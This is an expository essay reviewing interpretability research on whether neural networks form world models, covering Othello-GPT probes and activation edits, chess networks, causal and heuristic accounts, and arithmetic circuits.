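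Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained two versions of Othello-GPT. Both have 512 activations per layer for each move in the list and a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each square that players can fill. Both started with random weights, and nothing in their design indicated that B4 is next to C4. One version learned from 20 million computer-generated games of random legal moves, and the other from human games in two online collections totalling about 140,000 games. On games not used in training, the top prediction was an illegal move 0.01 per cent of the time for the first version and 5.17 per cent for the second, compared with 93.29 per cent for an untrained network.

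To test whether the network had memorised its games, Li and colleagues trained another copy on 20 million games that never began with C5, which excluded a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate was still only 0.02 per cent. They acknowledge that other openings can lead to some of the same boards, but the network receives only lists of moves, so it could not have memorised the missing ones.

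Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. The best linear probes were wrong about 20.4 per cent of the squares, not much better than the 26.7 per cent error on an untrained network. Probes with one hidden layer were wrong about only 1.7 per cent. On an untrained network, these probes did hardly better than linear ones, with errors of at least 25.4 per cent, so their accuracy on the trained network did not come from working out the board themselves from a scrambled list of moves. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represents the board, but that the representation "appears to be nonlinear in an essential way".

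### One altered square

Suppose Black opens with E3. The board now has black tiles on D4, E3, E4 and E5 and a white tile on D5. White can play D3, enclosing D4; F3, enclosing E4; or F5, enclosing E5. A well-trained network gives each of these moves a probability of about one third.

Now suppose an experimenter edits the activations so that the probe reads white on D4. D3 should become illegal, because there is no longer a black tile between it and D5. Three new moves should become legal, because with white on D4, F2 would enclose E3, F4 would enclose E4, and F6 would enclose E5. If the later layers use the board, the network's list should change from D3, F3 and F5 to F2, F3, F4, F5 and F6. No real game could produce this list after one move, since the board then always has four black tiles and one white.

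Li and colleagues made their edits with the method that trains networks, but applied it to the activations instead of the weights. If *x* is the list of activations, *B*′ the altered board and *L* the penalty for the probe's failure to read *B*′ from *x*, each step replaces *x* with

*x*′ = *x* − *α* ∂*L*/∂*x*

where *α* sets the size of the step. They edited only the activations for the latest move in the list, but had to do so at several layers in a row, because each layer also brings in information from earlier moves, which the edit has not touched. In one of their cases, they changed the colour on C4 at the fifth layer, and at the next layer the probe read the original colour again. After they repeated the edit at later layers, the new colour stayed. The network's predictions contained no errors before the edit, judged by the real board, and none afterwards, judged by the altered one.

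They ran 1,000 tests on altered boards that could occur in a game and another 1,000 on boards that could not. If the altered board allowed *N* moves, they took the network's *N* most probable moves and counted the illegal moves on this list plus the legal moves missing from it. Without an edit, the average was 2.68 errors for the possible boards and 2.59 for the impossible ones. With edits from the fourth layer to the last, it fell to 0.12 and 0.06. Every illegal move on the list takes the place of a legal one, so an incorrect list has at least two errors. The averages therefore mean that at least 94 per cent of the lists were entirely correct for the possible boards and at least 97 per cent for the impossible ones.

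The impossible boards matter because the network cannot have learned from its training games which moves follow them. But many narrow rules that each check a few squares could still produce the correct list of legal moves.

Li and colleagues also used edits to find out which squares a prediction depended on. They changed each square of the internal board in turn and recorded how far the probability of the network's top predicted move fell. In the version trained on random games, the squares that mattered were nearly always the ones that made the move legal. If a move enclosed tiles along two lines, the network still predicted it after an edit to one line, because the other line still made it legal. In the version trained on human games, many other squares mattered as well, which makes sense because the players were trying to win.

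### "Mine" and "yours"

A year later, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, used the weights that Li and colleagues had published to probe the version trained on random games again. They trained linear probes with different labels, classifying each square as holding a tile of the player about to move ("mine"), holding a tile of the opponent ("yours"), or empty.

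| Probe | Categories | Accuracy at the best layer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | black, white, empty | 75.0 |
| One hidden layer | black, white, empty | 98.7 |
| Linear | mine, yours, empty | 99.6 |

The linear probes gave different results because ownership depends on whose turn it is. A black tile is "mine" when Black is about to move and "yours" when White is. To get colour from ownership, a probe has to combine two yes-or-no facts, who owns the tile and whose turn it is, in the way the corridor lamp combines its two switches, and no weighted sum can do that. A linear probe can still identify empty squares. Just under half of the squares are empty on average, so a probe that identified all of these and guessed the colour of every tile would be right about 74 per cent of the time, and the linear colour probes did barely better than that.

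With a linear representation, an edit becomes a single addition. Nanda and colleagues took the direction in the activations that the probe associates with "mine", "yours" or "empty" for a given square, and added a multiple of it at each layer. They compared this with the earlier method, using the same count of errors per list:

| Change to one square | No edit | Earlier method | Adding a direction |
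|---|---|---|---|
| Turn the tile | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Remove the tile | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

They could also explain part of how the network works out the board. Attention heads are the parts of a transformer layer that collect information from earlier positions. Some heads in Othello-GPT collect it from every other move, so they gather either the current player's moves or the opponent's, which suits a network that represents squares as "mine" or "yours". Heads in the first layer pass on which squares already appear in the list of moves. After this step, a probe could tell empty squares from occupied ones with 98.9 per cent accuracy.

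Another linear direction marks the tiles that the latest move has turned. When Nanda and colleagues subtracted this direction for one of these tiles, the predictions shifted towards those for a board on which the tile had not turned, and errors fell from 1.69 to 0.49. The network cannot be updating a stored board after each move throughout a game, because 60 successive updates would need about 60 layers and it has eight. It must work out the current board from the whole list of moves in fewer steps. These experiments are therefore evidence that the network represents the state of the board, but not that it repeatedly applies a transition rule.

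The network's internal board does not explain every prediction either. From about the thirtieth move, researchers can often read the correct legal moves from an earlier layer than the correct board. Nanda and colleagues suggest that simpler calculations are enough late in the game, when nearly every empty square may be a legal move, and other researchers have since found many narrow rules in the network. The board still affects predictions at this stage, since editing it reduced errors from 1.99 to 0.11. The network may combine several methods, or it may make a rough prediction early and use the board to refine it in later layers.

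### What a failed search shows

The network's weights were the same in both studies, so it had represented ownership all along. In 2022 the board seemed to have no simple linear form only because the researchers had probed for pieces by colour rather than by owner. This is a problem for the constitutive version of the explainability claim.

Nanda and colleagues similarly warn against "projecting our preconceptions" onto a network. Whether an Othello move is legal depends only on which tiles belong to the player making it, although people picture the board in black and white. Their other example is a hypothetical network that calculates gravity and has a neuron whose value is the square of the distance between two objects. This could be called a non-linear representation of the distance or a linear representation of its square, but the second description may be more natural because gravity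 depends on the square. Whether a network meets a requirement that the read-out be simple therefore depends on which quantities people think to read out.

Li and colleagues had unusually good conditions for finding Othello's board. They knew the rules, could calculate the true state of every square, and had unlimited data, yet their linear probes failed because of how they had labelled two of the three categories. Researchers who study a large language model don't have a complete list of the states it might represent or know the right way to divide them up, so their failure to find a world model is weaker evidence that none exists.

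This does not justify assuming that a model is there. If every failed search could be blamed on the wrong question, no result could count against a model's existence. In 2022, the evidence that Othello-GPT represented the board was that non-linear probes had worked and edits had produced the right moves. There is no such evidence for a network on which every method tried has failed. Repeated failures with many different questions should also lower confidence that a model exists, especially if the network performs poorly.

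The later study gives some support to the engineering version of the claim. Once Nanda and colleagues had a better description of the network's internal board, they could remove a tile by a much simpler method and with a fifth as many errors as before. Understanding the network better let them control it better, but the 2022 edits had already shown that the network used its internal board.

### Pieces and players in chess

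These results came from the network trained on random games. *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (Karvonen, 2024) reports that the same techniques had worked poorly on the version trained on human games. Networks might form reliable representations of the board only from artificial data, but Karvonen suspected that the problem was too few games, and trained two networks on 16 million human games of chess, about 120 times as many as the Othello network had been given.

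The networks received each game as a string of characters, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", and learned to predict the next character. One had 8 layers and 25 million weights, and the other had 16 layers and 50 million weights. The larger one made legal moves 99.8 per cent of the time. Karvonen sampled 100 games, and none matched a training game beyond the tenth turn.

He used linear probes to sort each square into one of 13 categories: empty, or one of six kinds of piece belonging to either side. Following Nanda and colleagues, he trained one set of probes for White's turns and another for Black's, so no probe had to account for whose turn it was. The best probes classified 99.6 per cent of squares correctly in the larger network, compared with 74.7 per cent in an untrained copy.

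For the edits, Karvonen found a piece that the network was about to move and subtracted the direction for that piece on that square. The written record of the game still contained the piece. He then drew five moves from the network for each of 5,000 positions and checked them against both boards. These are the results for the larger network:

| | Legal on the real board (%) | Legal with the piece removed (%) |
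|---|---|---|
| Without the edit | 99.9 | 40.5 |
| With the edit | 85.4 | 92.0 |

An edit that merely discouraged the network from moving the missing piece would produce part of this gain, because most of the unedited network's failures on the altered board were moves of that piece. The fall from 99.9 to 85.4 per cent on the real board is more informative, because it came from the network moving other pieces onto occupied squares. For example, the queen can legally move from d3 to c2 if the pawn on c2 is removed, but not while the pawn is there. Discouraging the pawn's own moves would not by itself make the network play that queen move.

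The chess edits were less precise than the Othello ones. After Karvonen deleted the pawn on c2, the probe still found the other pawns but showed them less distinctly. The size of the edit also mattered. When he tried several sizes for each position and kept whichever worked, the share of legal moves rose to about 98 per cent, but this is an upper limit because he chose the size after seeing the results. When he edited only one layer of the smaller network, the edits succeeded 7.7 per cent of the time at the first layer, 85.5 per cent at the best layer and 42.5 per cent at the last.

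The moves in human games also depend on the players' skill. Karvonen trained a linear probe to tell players with ratings below 1550 from those above 2050, and it was right 90.5 per cent of the time, against 69.3 per cent on an untrained network. To test whether the network used this information, he averaged its activations over 2,000 games by strong players, subtracted the average for 2,000 games by weak ones, and added the difference to the activations during play. Against a weak setting of the chess program Stockfish, the larger network's win rate rose only from 69.6 to 72.3 per cent in ordinary games, but from 16.7 to 43.2 per cent in games that began with 20 random moves. Subtracting the difference instead of adding it reduced the win rate in ordinary games to 11.9 per cent.

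Games that begin with random moves look like the work of poor players, and the probe classified 99.4 per cent of them that way. The network had learned to predict what people would play, so after a bad opening it apparently predicted bad moves. Its world model, in the sense of a represented state, therefore includes something about the people who produced the text, which is not part of the board state.

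### Seven more networks

Most of the Othello evidence came from one small model design. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game, including GPT-2, Llama 2 and Mistral. After training on the full set of random games, every model's top prediction was illegal less than 0.1 per cent of the time. When the models had to produce two moves, error rates rose to between 2.8 and 6.2 per cent. Earlier training on ordinary text usually made the models worse at Othello when they had few games to learn from.

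Yuan and Søgaard compared the final-layer activations of two models on the same games, without training probes or editing activations. They looked for a linear map that turned one model's activations into the other's. After this mapping, the similarity between the two sets ranged from 69.2 to 97.2 per cent, depending on the pair of models, the data and the method. They also found that the activations for neighbouring squares tended to be close together in examples they examined. They consider this considerably stronger evidence of an internal board than the earlier probes provided.

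It seems weaker. The models compared had learned from only 20,000 games, and between 24 and 38 per cent of their top predictions on random games were illegal. Their activations were similar even though none could reliably tell which moves were legal. Two networks that receive the same list of moves may well process it in similar ways without either representing the colours of the tiles. The abstract also claims up to 99 per cent accuracy in matching moves to positions on the board, but the main comparison measures similarity, not accuracy, and none of its scores reaches 99 per cent. The study does show that many designs can learn the game, but probes and edits are needed to test whether they all do so using an internal board like Othello-GPT's.

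### How the board gets there

Rohekar, Gurwicz and colleagues (2024), in *A Causal World Model Underlying Next Token Prediction*, object that the work on board states does not explain how a network encodes the board or why attention can represent it. They also point out that a board state belongs to a single game and does not describe the process that generates the moves. They propose that the network represents which moves made which later moves possible.

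In one of their examples, Black's first move turns a tile black, and Black's next move is legal only because of that tile. White's move in between does not depend on Black's first. A diagram of the game should therefore have an arrow from Black's first move to Black's second, but none from Black's first move to White's reply. Rohekar and colleagues use a standard kind of causal model, in which the value of each item is a weighted sum of the values of its direct causes plus a contribution of its own:

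*X* = *GX* + *U*, and therefore *X* = (*I* − *G*)⁻¹*U*

*X* lists the values of the moves, *U* lists their separate contributions, and *G* lists the strengths of the arrows. The matrix (*I* − *G*)⁻¹ gives the total influence of each move on each later one, along all paths between them. An attention head also multiplies a list of values by a matrix whose entries set how much each position draws on each earlier position. Rohekar and colleagues rescale this matrix, treat it as (*I* − *G*)⁻¹, and use statistical tests of independence to work out the arrows. They then score how clearly the tests separate dependent pairs of moves from independent ones.

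Rohekar and colleagues applied the method to the last attention layer of the Othello-GPT trained on human games and tested the network on 1,000 random games, which differ from anything in its training. It predicted a legal move 95 per cent of the time on average, but 88 per cent after 15 moves. The structure was clearer when the predicted move was legal than when it was illegal, and the difference was statistically significant for lists of 15 to 22 moves. A chess network also made more legal moves when its structure was clearer. Switching off the attention heads with the clearest structure reduced the networks' accuracy more than switching off those with the least clear structure.

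Rohekar and colleagues are right that decoding a board and editing it do not explain how the network produced it. Nanda and colleagues had begun to trace how the first layer marks empty squares, but nobody in these studies traced the whole calculation. The new proposal leaves a similar gap. Rohekar and colleagues impose the interpretation of attention as a causal model, and their scores mostly show that clear structure correlates with legal moves. Switching off attention heads shows that some matter more than others, but not that the predictions depend on the arrows in the causal model. A closer equivalent of the Othello edits would be to remove one arrow and check whether the network stopped predicting the moves that depended on it and no others.

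The proposal also does not explain why training would lead to such a structure. Rohekar and colleagues suggest that a causal model may be more compact than a collection of surface regularities, and therefore more likely to be learned. This conjecture is reasonable, but their experiments do not test it because they use already trained networks.

### Edits that work by an unusual route

Editing Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board changes its moves, which Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, take as confirmation that the representation plays a causal role. Critics of such experiments reply that an edit can have the right effect without acting on the part of the network that normally produces that effect. In 2023, Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda described one way this can happen.

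A very small network is enough to show the problem. It copies its input *x* into two of its three activations and leaves the other at zero, so that *h*₁ = *x*, *h*₂ = 0 and *h*₃ = *x*. Its output is

*y* = 2*h*₂ + *h*₃

In normal use, the output equals *x*, which reaches it only through *h*₃. The activation *h*₁ also contains *x*, but nothing uses it. The activation *h*₂ could affect the output but never does, because it is always zero.

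Suppose that *x* is 0 and an experimenter wants the network to act as if it were 1. She takes the activations from a run where *x* is 1 and copies in only the part that lies along the direction halfway between *h*₁ and *h*₂. The activations change from (0, 0, 0) to (0.5, 0.5, 0), and the output becomes 1, as she predicted. This doesn't show that the network represents *x* along that direction, because *h*₃, which normally carries the information, has not changed. Her edit used the correlation between *h*₁ and *x* to switch on *h*₂, a route the network never uses.

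In a 2024 reply, Zhengxuan Wu and co-authors argued that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under the definition that Makelov and his co-authors used, and that the cases found in real networks resulted from how the edits were trained and tested. The reply makes it harder to dismiss an edit just because part of it falls on activations that later layers ignore, since good edits will often do this too when a network spreads information over many activations. The small network still shows that getting the right output from an edit is not enough to identify the route the network normally uses.

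The danger is greatest when researchers search for whichever direction has the desired effect on the output, because the search can settle on an unused route. Researchers trained the Othello probes to predict the board from the activations, without considering the moves an edit would cause. An unused route would also be unlikely to give the right list of moves by accident for changes all over the board, including on impossible boards. However, both methods push the activations at layer after layer, which does not happen in an ordinary game. The edits show that later layers respond to these directions as they would to a board, but they show less precisely how those layers behave without edits.

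Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained their own versions of Othello-GPT and edited them one layer at a time. They changed the activations for one position into those for another, then compared the resulting predictions with the correct ones. In an eight-layer network, the edits worked best in the middle layers and early in the game. They had no effect in the last two layers, although a linear probe could read the board there with 99.5 per cent accuracy. A one-layer network played legally about 95 per cent of the time, and the board could be read from its activations, but editing the board did not steer its moves. A network with four layers and one attention head per layer did respond to edits.

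Using probes alone would have placed the board's influence in the wrong layers. Hazineh and colleagues conclude that the deep network uses its board halfway through and that the shallow network does not use its board at all. The conclusion about the shallow network may go too far. An edit made after the only layer can affect only the final conversion into move probabilities, and a weighted sum over the board's squares cannot work out which lines are enclosed. The board may be left over from a calculation that has already finished, or it may never have mattered, and editing it at that point cannot establish which.

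### Edits that have to last

The Othello and chess edits test the network's prediction of the next move. A simulator also has to use each prediction as the starting point for the next. If researchers edit its state and it then continues correctly on its own, that is evidence about how it gets from one state to the next, as well as about the state itself.

Liu and Chen's 2026 study of colliding objects comes close to such a test. Their successful changes of velocity used only four directions among the network's 192 activations. They found these directions by comparing 1,024 pairs of runs with and without a change in velocity, and fitted a formula that gives the edit for any requested change. Random edits of the same size did not produce the intended course in any of the three new networks. They fitted the formula only to separate changes in horizontal or vertical velocity, but it also worked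 when they requested both at once, in about 90 per cent of the new cases for a typical network.

The four directions are only part of the internal state. The effect of an edit soon spread to the rest of the activations, so Liu and Chen describe the directions as a compact point of entry. The network's training had also included runs in which an object's velocity suddenly changed, so the edits put it into a kind of state it had been trained to continue from. This is an easier test than editing an Othello network to represent an impossible board.

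*RolloutFaith* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a broader test of three world models in the engineers' sense: DIAMOND, DreamerV3 and STORM. Each predicts the upcoming frames of a game or of a pole balanced on a cart. In each edited run, the model generated four frames without interference, received a single edit during the fifth, and then generated eight more by itself. Yao and colleagues compared each edited run with an unedited one that had the same actions and random noise.

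They first tried an ideal correction, which replaces the model's activations with those it would have computed from the real scene. In one platform game, this raised STORM's accuracy about the terrain from 72.2 to 96.4 per cent at the moment of the edit. Eight frames later, accuracy was 70.0 per cent with the edit and 61.3 per cent without it, so the advantage had shrunk from 24.2 points to 8.7. Averaged over the eight frames after the edit, the ideal correction improved predictions in all nine combinations of model and task, though in five of them the benefit faded during the run.

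Practical methods must work out the correction without access to the real scene. Yao and colleagues tested ten of these, including methods based on probes and a version of Liu and Chen's. The ideal correction beat the best of them in eight of the nine combinations. The Liu and Chen version changed later accuracy by between −0.10 and +1.09 percentage points, and many of the gains across all ten methods were too small to distinguish from zero. Training one method to improve the next four frames, instead of only the current one, helped somewhat. The ideal correction shows that the models can use a better state, but it replaces a whole set of activations at once, so the result doesn't show which part represents the terrain or the pole.

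Yao and colleagues also tested where the effect of an edit was stored after the editing stopped. They reset one component at a time to its unedited value and measured how much of the benefit disappeared. In DreamerV3 the effect persisted through the model's internal memory, and in STORM through both the memory and the latest generated frame. In DIAMOND it persisted through the latest frame, because the model had generated a better frame that then became its next input.

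## Compact rules or many separate heuristics

The edits to Othello-GPT's activations show that the network uses a representation of the board, but not how it works out who owns each tile. A programmer would write one rule for all squares: if a new tile encloses a line of the opponent's tiles, flip them. A network might instead contain hundreds of narrow rules that each apply to particular squares and are right only most of the time. Researchers call this a bag of heuristics. It would not meet Mitchell's definition of a world model, which requires a model to be compressed. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* she also asks that a model be "algorithmically efficient", meaning that the system can get answers from it without too much work.

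### Description length

A method's description length is the number of bits needed to write it out in full in an agreed language. A table of the sums of any two whole numbers from 0 to 99 has 10,000 entries of eight bits each, or 80,000 bits. Instructions for adding column by column and carrying might take 200 characters of a programming language, or 1,600 bits. For numbers up to 999, the table grows to a million entries, while the instructions stay the same. A bag of heuristics is usually shorter than the table, because each rule covers many cases, but longer than the instructions, because it has to list every rule separately.

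A short method that gets many cases right is unlikely to have done so by luck. There are fewer than 2ᵏ⁺¹ possible descriptions of *k* bits or less. If the answers to *n* yes-or-no questions followed no pattern at all, the chance that any of these descriptions would get every answer right is below

2ᵏ⁺¹ / 2ⁿ

For a method of 1,600 bits and 2,000 questions, this probability is less than one in 10¹¹⁹. The method has almost certainly found a real regularity and will keep working wherever that regularity holds. The calculation doesn't support this conclusion for a table with a separate entry for each question, because *k* is at least as large as *n*. Worden's multiplication program has this weakness.

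A compact method should also be easier to explain, since a person can read 200 characters of instructions and work out what they do with numbers nobody has tried. But a very short formula may use mathematics that few people know, and a beginner may understand each rule in a bag of heuristics, even though nobody could keep track of how thousands of them interact.

### How Othello-GPT updates its board

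In mid-2024 a group of student researchers reported that Othello-GPT computes its board with "many independent decision rules that are localized to small parts of the board", as Mitchell quotes them. They worked out which moves and squares activated individual neurons, and used linear probes to find out how each neuron's activity changed the internal board. One neuron in the second layer marks B4, C4 and D4 as "yours" if a player has just moved to A4 while B4 and C4 are occupied. Another rule marks B4 as empty if B4 does not appear before A4 in the list of moves.

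The first rule is probably right in any given case, but the rules of Othello don't guarantee it. If the move to A4 encloses tiles along the row, B4 now belongs to the player who has just moved, so it counts as "yours", and C4 and D4 probably do too. But the move may be legal only because it encloses tiles along a column or a diagonal, in which case C4 may still belong to the other player. Other rules then have to outweigh the mistake. The rule also applies only to these squares, so the network needs other neurons for the same situation elsewhere on the board.

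The students presented their general claim as a conjecture. They had traced only a few rules in detail and could not rule out that the network also contains a short general algorithm. Mitchell noted that, as far as she knew, the report had not been peer reviewed.

Two of the same researchers took part in a more systematic follow-up, *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025). The team fitted a decision tree to each neuron to predict its activity from the answers to up to four yes-or-no questions about the board and the latest move. In the sixth of the network's eight layers, the trees predicted 913 of 2,048 neurons well, with an *R*² above 0.7. The network still predicted legal moves accurately when the team replaced such neurons with their trees, but its performance dropped sharply when they removed the neurons instead.

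Singh and colleagues also tested whether the neurons do what the trees imply. For each of the 60 playable squares, they chose two patterns of tiles that make a move there legal, and switched off the neurons linked to the first pattern. The probability of the move fell by an average of 0.057 in positions with only the first pattern and 0.031 in positions with only the second. The move lost more than 99 per cent of its probability in 5.8 per cent of the first group and 1.5 per cent of the second. The abstract's claim of a five- to tenfold difference fits only the counts of these severe losses on squares away from the centre. The neurons matter for their own patterns, but the network usually has other ways to predict the same move, as Singh and colleagues acknowledge. They also mention work by Maar in 2025 that found circuits that pass on changes of ownership from move to move and do not consist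 of such rules.

Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, found that the probability Othello-GPT gives to illegal moves rises over the game, reaching 7.1 per cent at move 58. A program that applied the rules of Othello exactly would never give illegal moves any probability. The rise could come from errors that accumulate from fallible rules, or from the difficulty of computing the board from a longer list of moves. Cao and colleagues did not test either explanation.

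Finding many separate detectors does not by itself show that a network lacks a general rule. A program can check the squares for legal moves one after another, but a network with eight layers has to check them all nearly at once, so it needs separate neurons for separate places. Writing out the rule for legal moves for every possible combination of playable square, direction and number of enclosed tiles gives 960 patterns. A network with a perfect detector for each pattern would follow the rule exactly, and one sentence would describe all the detectors.

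The neurons that detect legal moves could be a nearly complete set of this kind. The rule about A4 is different, because it is sometimes wrong and no general rule of Othello generates it. But even a perfect set of 960 detectors would differ from a programmer's rule, which applies to every pattern. If the training games had never included one of the patterns, learning the other 959 would not necessarily have given the network a detector for it. An experimenter could test this by leaving a pattern out of the training games.

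Game-playing networks other than Othello-GPT may do more than match patterns. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues found in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* that the chess engine Leela represents its own best future moves, and that in some positions its choice of move depends on these representations.

### Adding numbers in a language model

Arithmetic is a good test of compactness because most people know a short method for it. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied how four language models with between 6 and 70 billion weights answer prompts such as "226 − 68 =". The models had to give the answer as a single token, without writing out any steps.

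Nikankin and colleagues first located the parts of the network that matter by using interchange interventions on one component at a time. In an eight-billion-weight version of Llama 3, they found a circuit that accounted for 96 per cent of performance. About 200 neurons in each of its later layers, or 1.5 per cent, were enough for each operation.

Many of these neurons respond to simple patterns. One is active when the answer to a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of numbers in that range. Others respond to a feature of one operand, such as whether it is even. Several such rules together can single out an answer. Suppose one rule raises the scores of numbers from 150 to 180, another those of numbers that end in 8, and a third those of numbers that leave a remainder of 4 when divided by 7. The first two leave 158, 168 and 178, and only 158 satisfies the third.

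Nikankin and colleagues used an automatic procedure that assigned 91 per cent of the important neurons to at least one type of heuristic. It matched a neuron to a heuristic if the problems that activated the neuron most strongly overlapped enough with the problems the heuristic should cover. When the researchers switched off all the neurons of one type, accuracy on matching problems fell by an average of 29 percentage points from about 95 per cent, more than on other problems. In a second test, they chose neurons whose heuristics applied to each particular problem. Switching off 25 of these per layer in the model Pythia reduced accuracy almost to zero.

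For the problems Llama got wrong, it had more relevant heuristic neurons, on average, than for those it got right, but together those neurons raised the score of the correct answer slightly less. This is how an answer might go wrong when many heuristics contribute to it, whereas someone who adds column by column makes a mistake at a particular step.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, reached a different conclusion from some of the same models. They propose that a language model represents a number *a* as a combination of *a* itself and

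cos(2π*a*/*T*), sin(2π*a*/*T*)  for *T* = 2, 5, 10 and 100

Each cosine and sine pair gives the position of a clock hand that goes round once every *T* numbers. For 37, the clock with ten positions points to 7 and the clock with two positions shows that it is odd. Because the number also increases along a straight line, Kantamneni and Tegmark call the shape a helix.

Researchers tested the helix by giving the model one addition problem and inserting activations for a number from another. The real activations raised the score of the other problem's answer by 8.34. Activations rebuilt from the helix's nine numbers raised it by 7.21, compared with 6.13 for a standard statistical compression to nine numbers. The model evidently uses much of what the helix contains. But the helix did worse than the standard compression on three other tasks, including integer division and multiplication by 1.5,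 so the model may also represent numbers in other ways.

Kantamneni and Tegmark describe how GPT-J adds two numbers, *a* and *b*. Attention heads move the helices that represent *a* and *b* to the last token, layers 14 to 18 build a helix for *a* + *b*, and layers 19 to 27 convert it into an answer. This would be a compact algorithm with an internal state that represents the sum. But they could not determine how the middle layers combine the two helices into one, which is the step that does the adding. They suspect that the layers use trigonometric identities. GPT-J also got only 80.5 per cent of the additions right, so if it does use this method, it does so imprecisely.

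The two accounts are closer than their titles suggest. Kantamneni and Tegmark model the input of each important neuron as a sum of waves in *a*, *b* and *a* + *b*. A neuron that follows a wave with a period of ten responds most to sums with a certain last digit, and Nikankin and colleagues would call that a heuristic. The accounts differ on how the heuristics are organised. If the heuristics are independent, their order does not matter and no stage has to represent the sum before the answer appears. Kantamneni and Tegmark's staged account predicts such a representation, and replacing the activations at the last token with a helix for *a* + *b* had much of the expected effect. This is good evidence that GPT-J represents the sum compactly, but nobody has shown that it also computes it that way.

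### Addition on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) give the clearest case of a compact algorithm in a trained network in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. They trained small transformers on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock, where a sum that passes the top starts again from zero. The clock had 113 positions, according to *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), which builds on their work. A table of the answers for every pair of numbers would have 12,769 entries.

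With seven positions, 3 + 5 gives 1. The network's method, applied to this example, has three steps:

1. Turn each number into an angle. The circle has seven equal parts of about 51.4 degrees, so 3 becomes 154.3 degrees and 5 becomes 257.1.
2. Add the angles. The network has only the cosines and sines, so it uses the identity cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*, and a similar one for the sine. The result is the cosine and sine of 411.4 degrees, which is the same direction as 51.4.
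3. Compare this direction with that of every possible answer *c*, by computing cos(2π(*a* + *b* − *c*)/7).

| *c* | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cos(2π(3 + 5 − *c*)/7) | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |

The score is highest for *c* = 1, because 3 + 5 − 1 is 7, a full turn. With 113 positions, the neighbours of the right answer would score 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer, and a little noise could change the result. The network avoids this by adding the scores from several clocks that turn at different speeds. With seven positions, a clock at the original speed and two others turning two and three times as fast give the right answer a total of 3 and every other answer −0.5.

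Nanda, Chan and colleagues confirmed the algorithm by analysing the weights and activations and by removing particular frequencies. They also used it to explain grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and only much later, and suddenly, starts to answer new ones correctly. They found that the network changed gradually. It memorised answers, then built up the circular algorithm, and finally removed the memorised parts. The sudden improvement came during the last phase, when the memorised answers no longer interfered with the algorithm. A network can therefore contain a table of memorised answers and a general rule at the same time.

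The direction for *a* + *b* may count as a causally complete model in Li and colleagues' sense, since the scores of all the answers follow from it. It is also learned, because no weighted sum of the separate inputs gives the cosine of a sum of angles. But it is not emergent, because anyone can read the sum from the output. If we treat *a* as the present state and *b* as a move around the circle, the network computes the next state with one rule that covers every case. The Othello experiments left open whether their network met this requirement. However, the world modelled here is tiny, and the network makes only one move in it.

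A compact method can be hard to recognise, even in modular arithmetic. Networks also learn modular multiplication, but researchers found that their internal activity seemed to involve every frequency, which suggested a more complicated method. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) argues that they had analysed the activity in the wrong terms. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, and a similar method works with remainders. For example, every number from 1 to 6 is the remainder when some power of 3 is divided by 7. The number 3 corresponds to 3¹, and 5 corresponds to 3⁵. To multiply them, we add the exponents and get 3⁶, which leaves a remainder of 1, just as 15 does. *The Discrete-Log Clock* reordered the numbers by exponent and found that only a few frequencies remained, which made the algorithm readable.

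The length of a description therefore depends on the terms it uses. A network that seems to have no short description may have one in terms that nobody has tried. Researchers found no good linear description of the Othello board, for example, until they tried "mine" and "yours". This possibility also weakens the case that Othello-GPT updates its board by heuristics alone, since the students described the update one neuron at a time. But nobody has found a short description of the update, so the possibility is only a reason to keep looking.

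### The same picture from two networks

The way a network is trained may affect whether it learns a compact method. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites earlier work in which different training settings produced qualitatively different mechanisms for the same addition task. Akarsh Kumar, Jeff Clune, Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley found a more striking contrast in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025).

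Kumar and co-authors used networks that draw pictures by taking the coordinates of each point and outputting its colour. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures over many generations by choosing the variants they liked. The researchers trained other networks in the usual way to reproduce the same pictures, one of which was a skull. They then displayed each internal neuron's values across all the points as a separate picture.

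The bred network represented the skull's left-right symmetry, and changing a single weight could open or close the mouth while leaving the rest of the skull intact. The trained network drew almost the same skull from disorganised fragments, and changing its weights tended to distort the picture. Kumar and co-authors call the trained network's organisation a fractured entangled representation, and suspect that large models have it too.

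No test of the finished picture could reveal this difference, because both networks give nearly the same colour at every point. The difference appears when someone tries to change the picture, just as the tic-tac-toe table falls short when the task changes. But the comparison put the trained network at a disadvantage, because it had to copy one skull and its training did not reward learning how skulls vary, while the bred network descended from a long line of other pictures. A language model trains on vast numbers of related situations, so reusable parts may be more useful to it. The result therefore shows what can happen, but not how often it happens in large models.

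### Epicycles

Mitchell concludes that if the Othello network does use a bag of heuristics, as conjectured, its model is more like Ptolemy's astronomy than a modern orrery. Ptolemy placed the earth at the centre and had each planet move on a small circle, called an epicycle, whose centre moved around a larger circle. The scheme predicted the planets' positions quite well, although its structure was wrong. Mitchell considers a bag of heuristics similarly accurate but neither efficient nor abstract, and doubts that it could adapt to new situations, such as Othello on a ten-by-ten board. She finds no strong evidence yet that language models have abstract world models.

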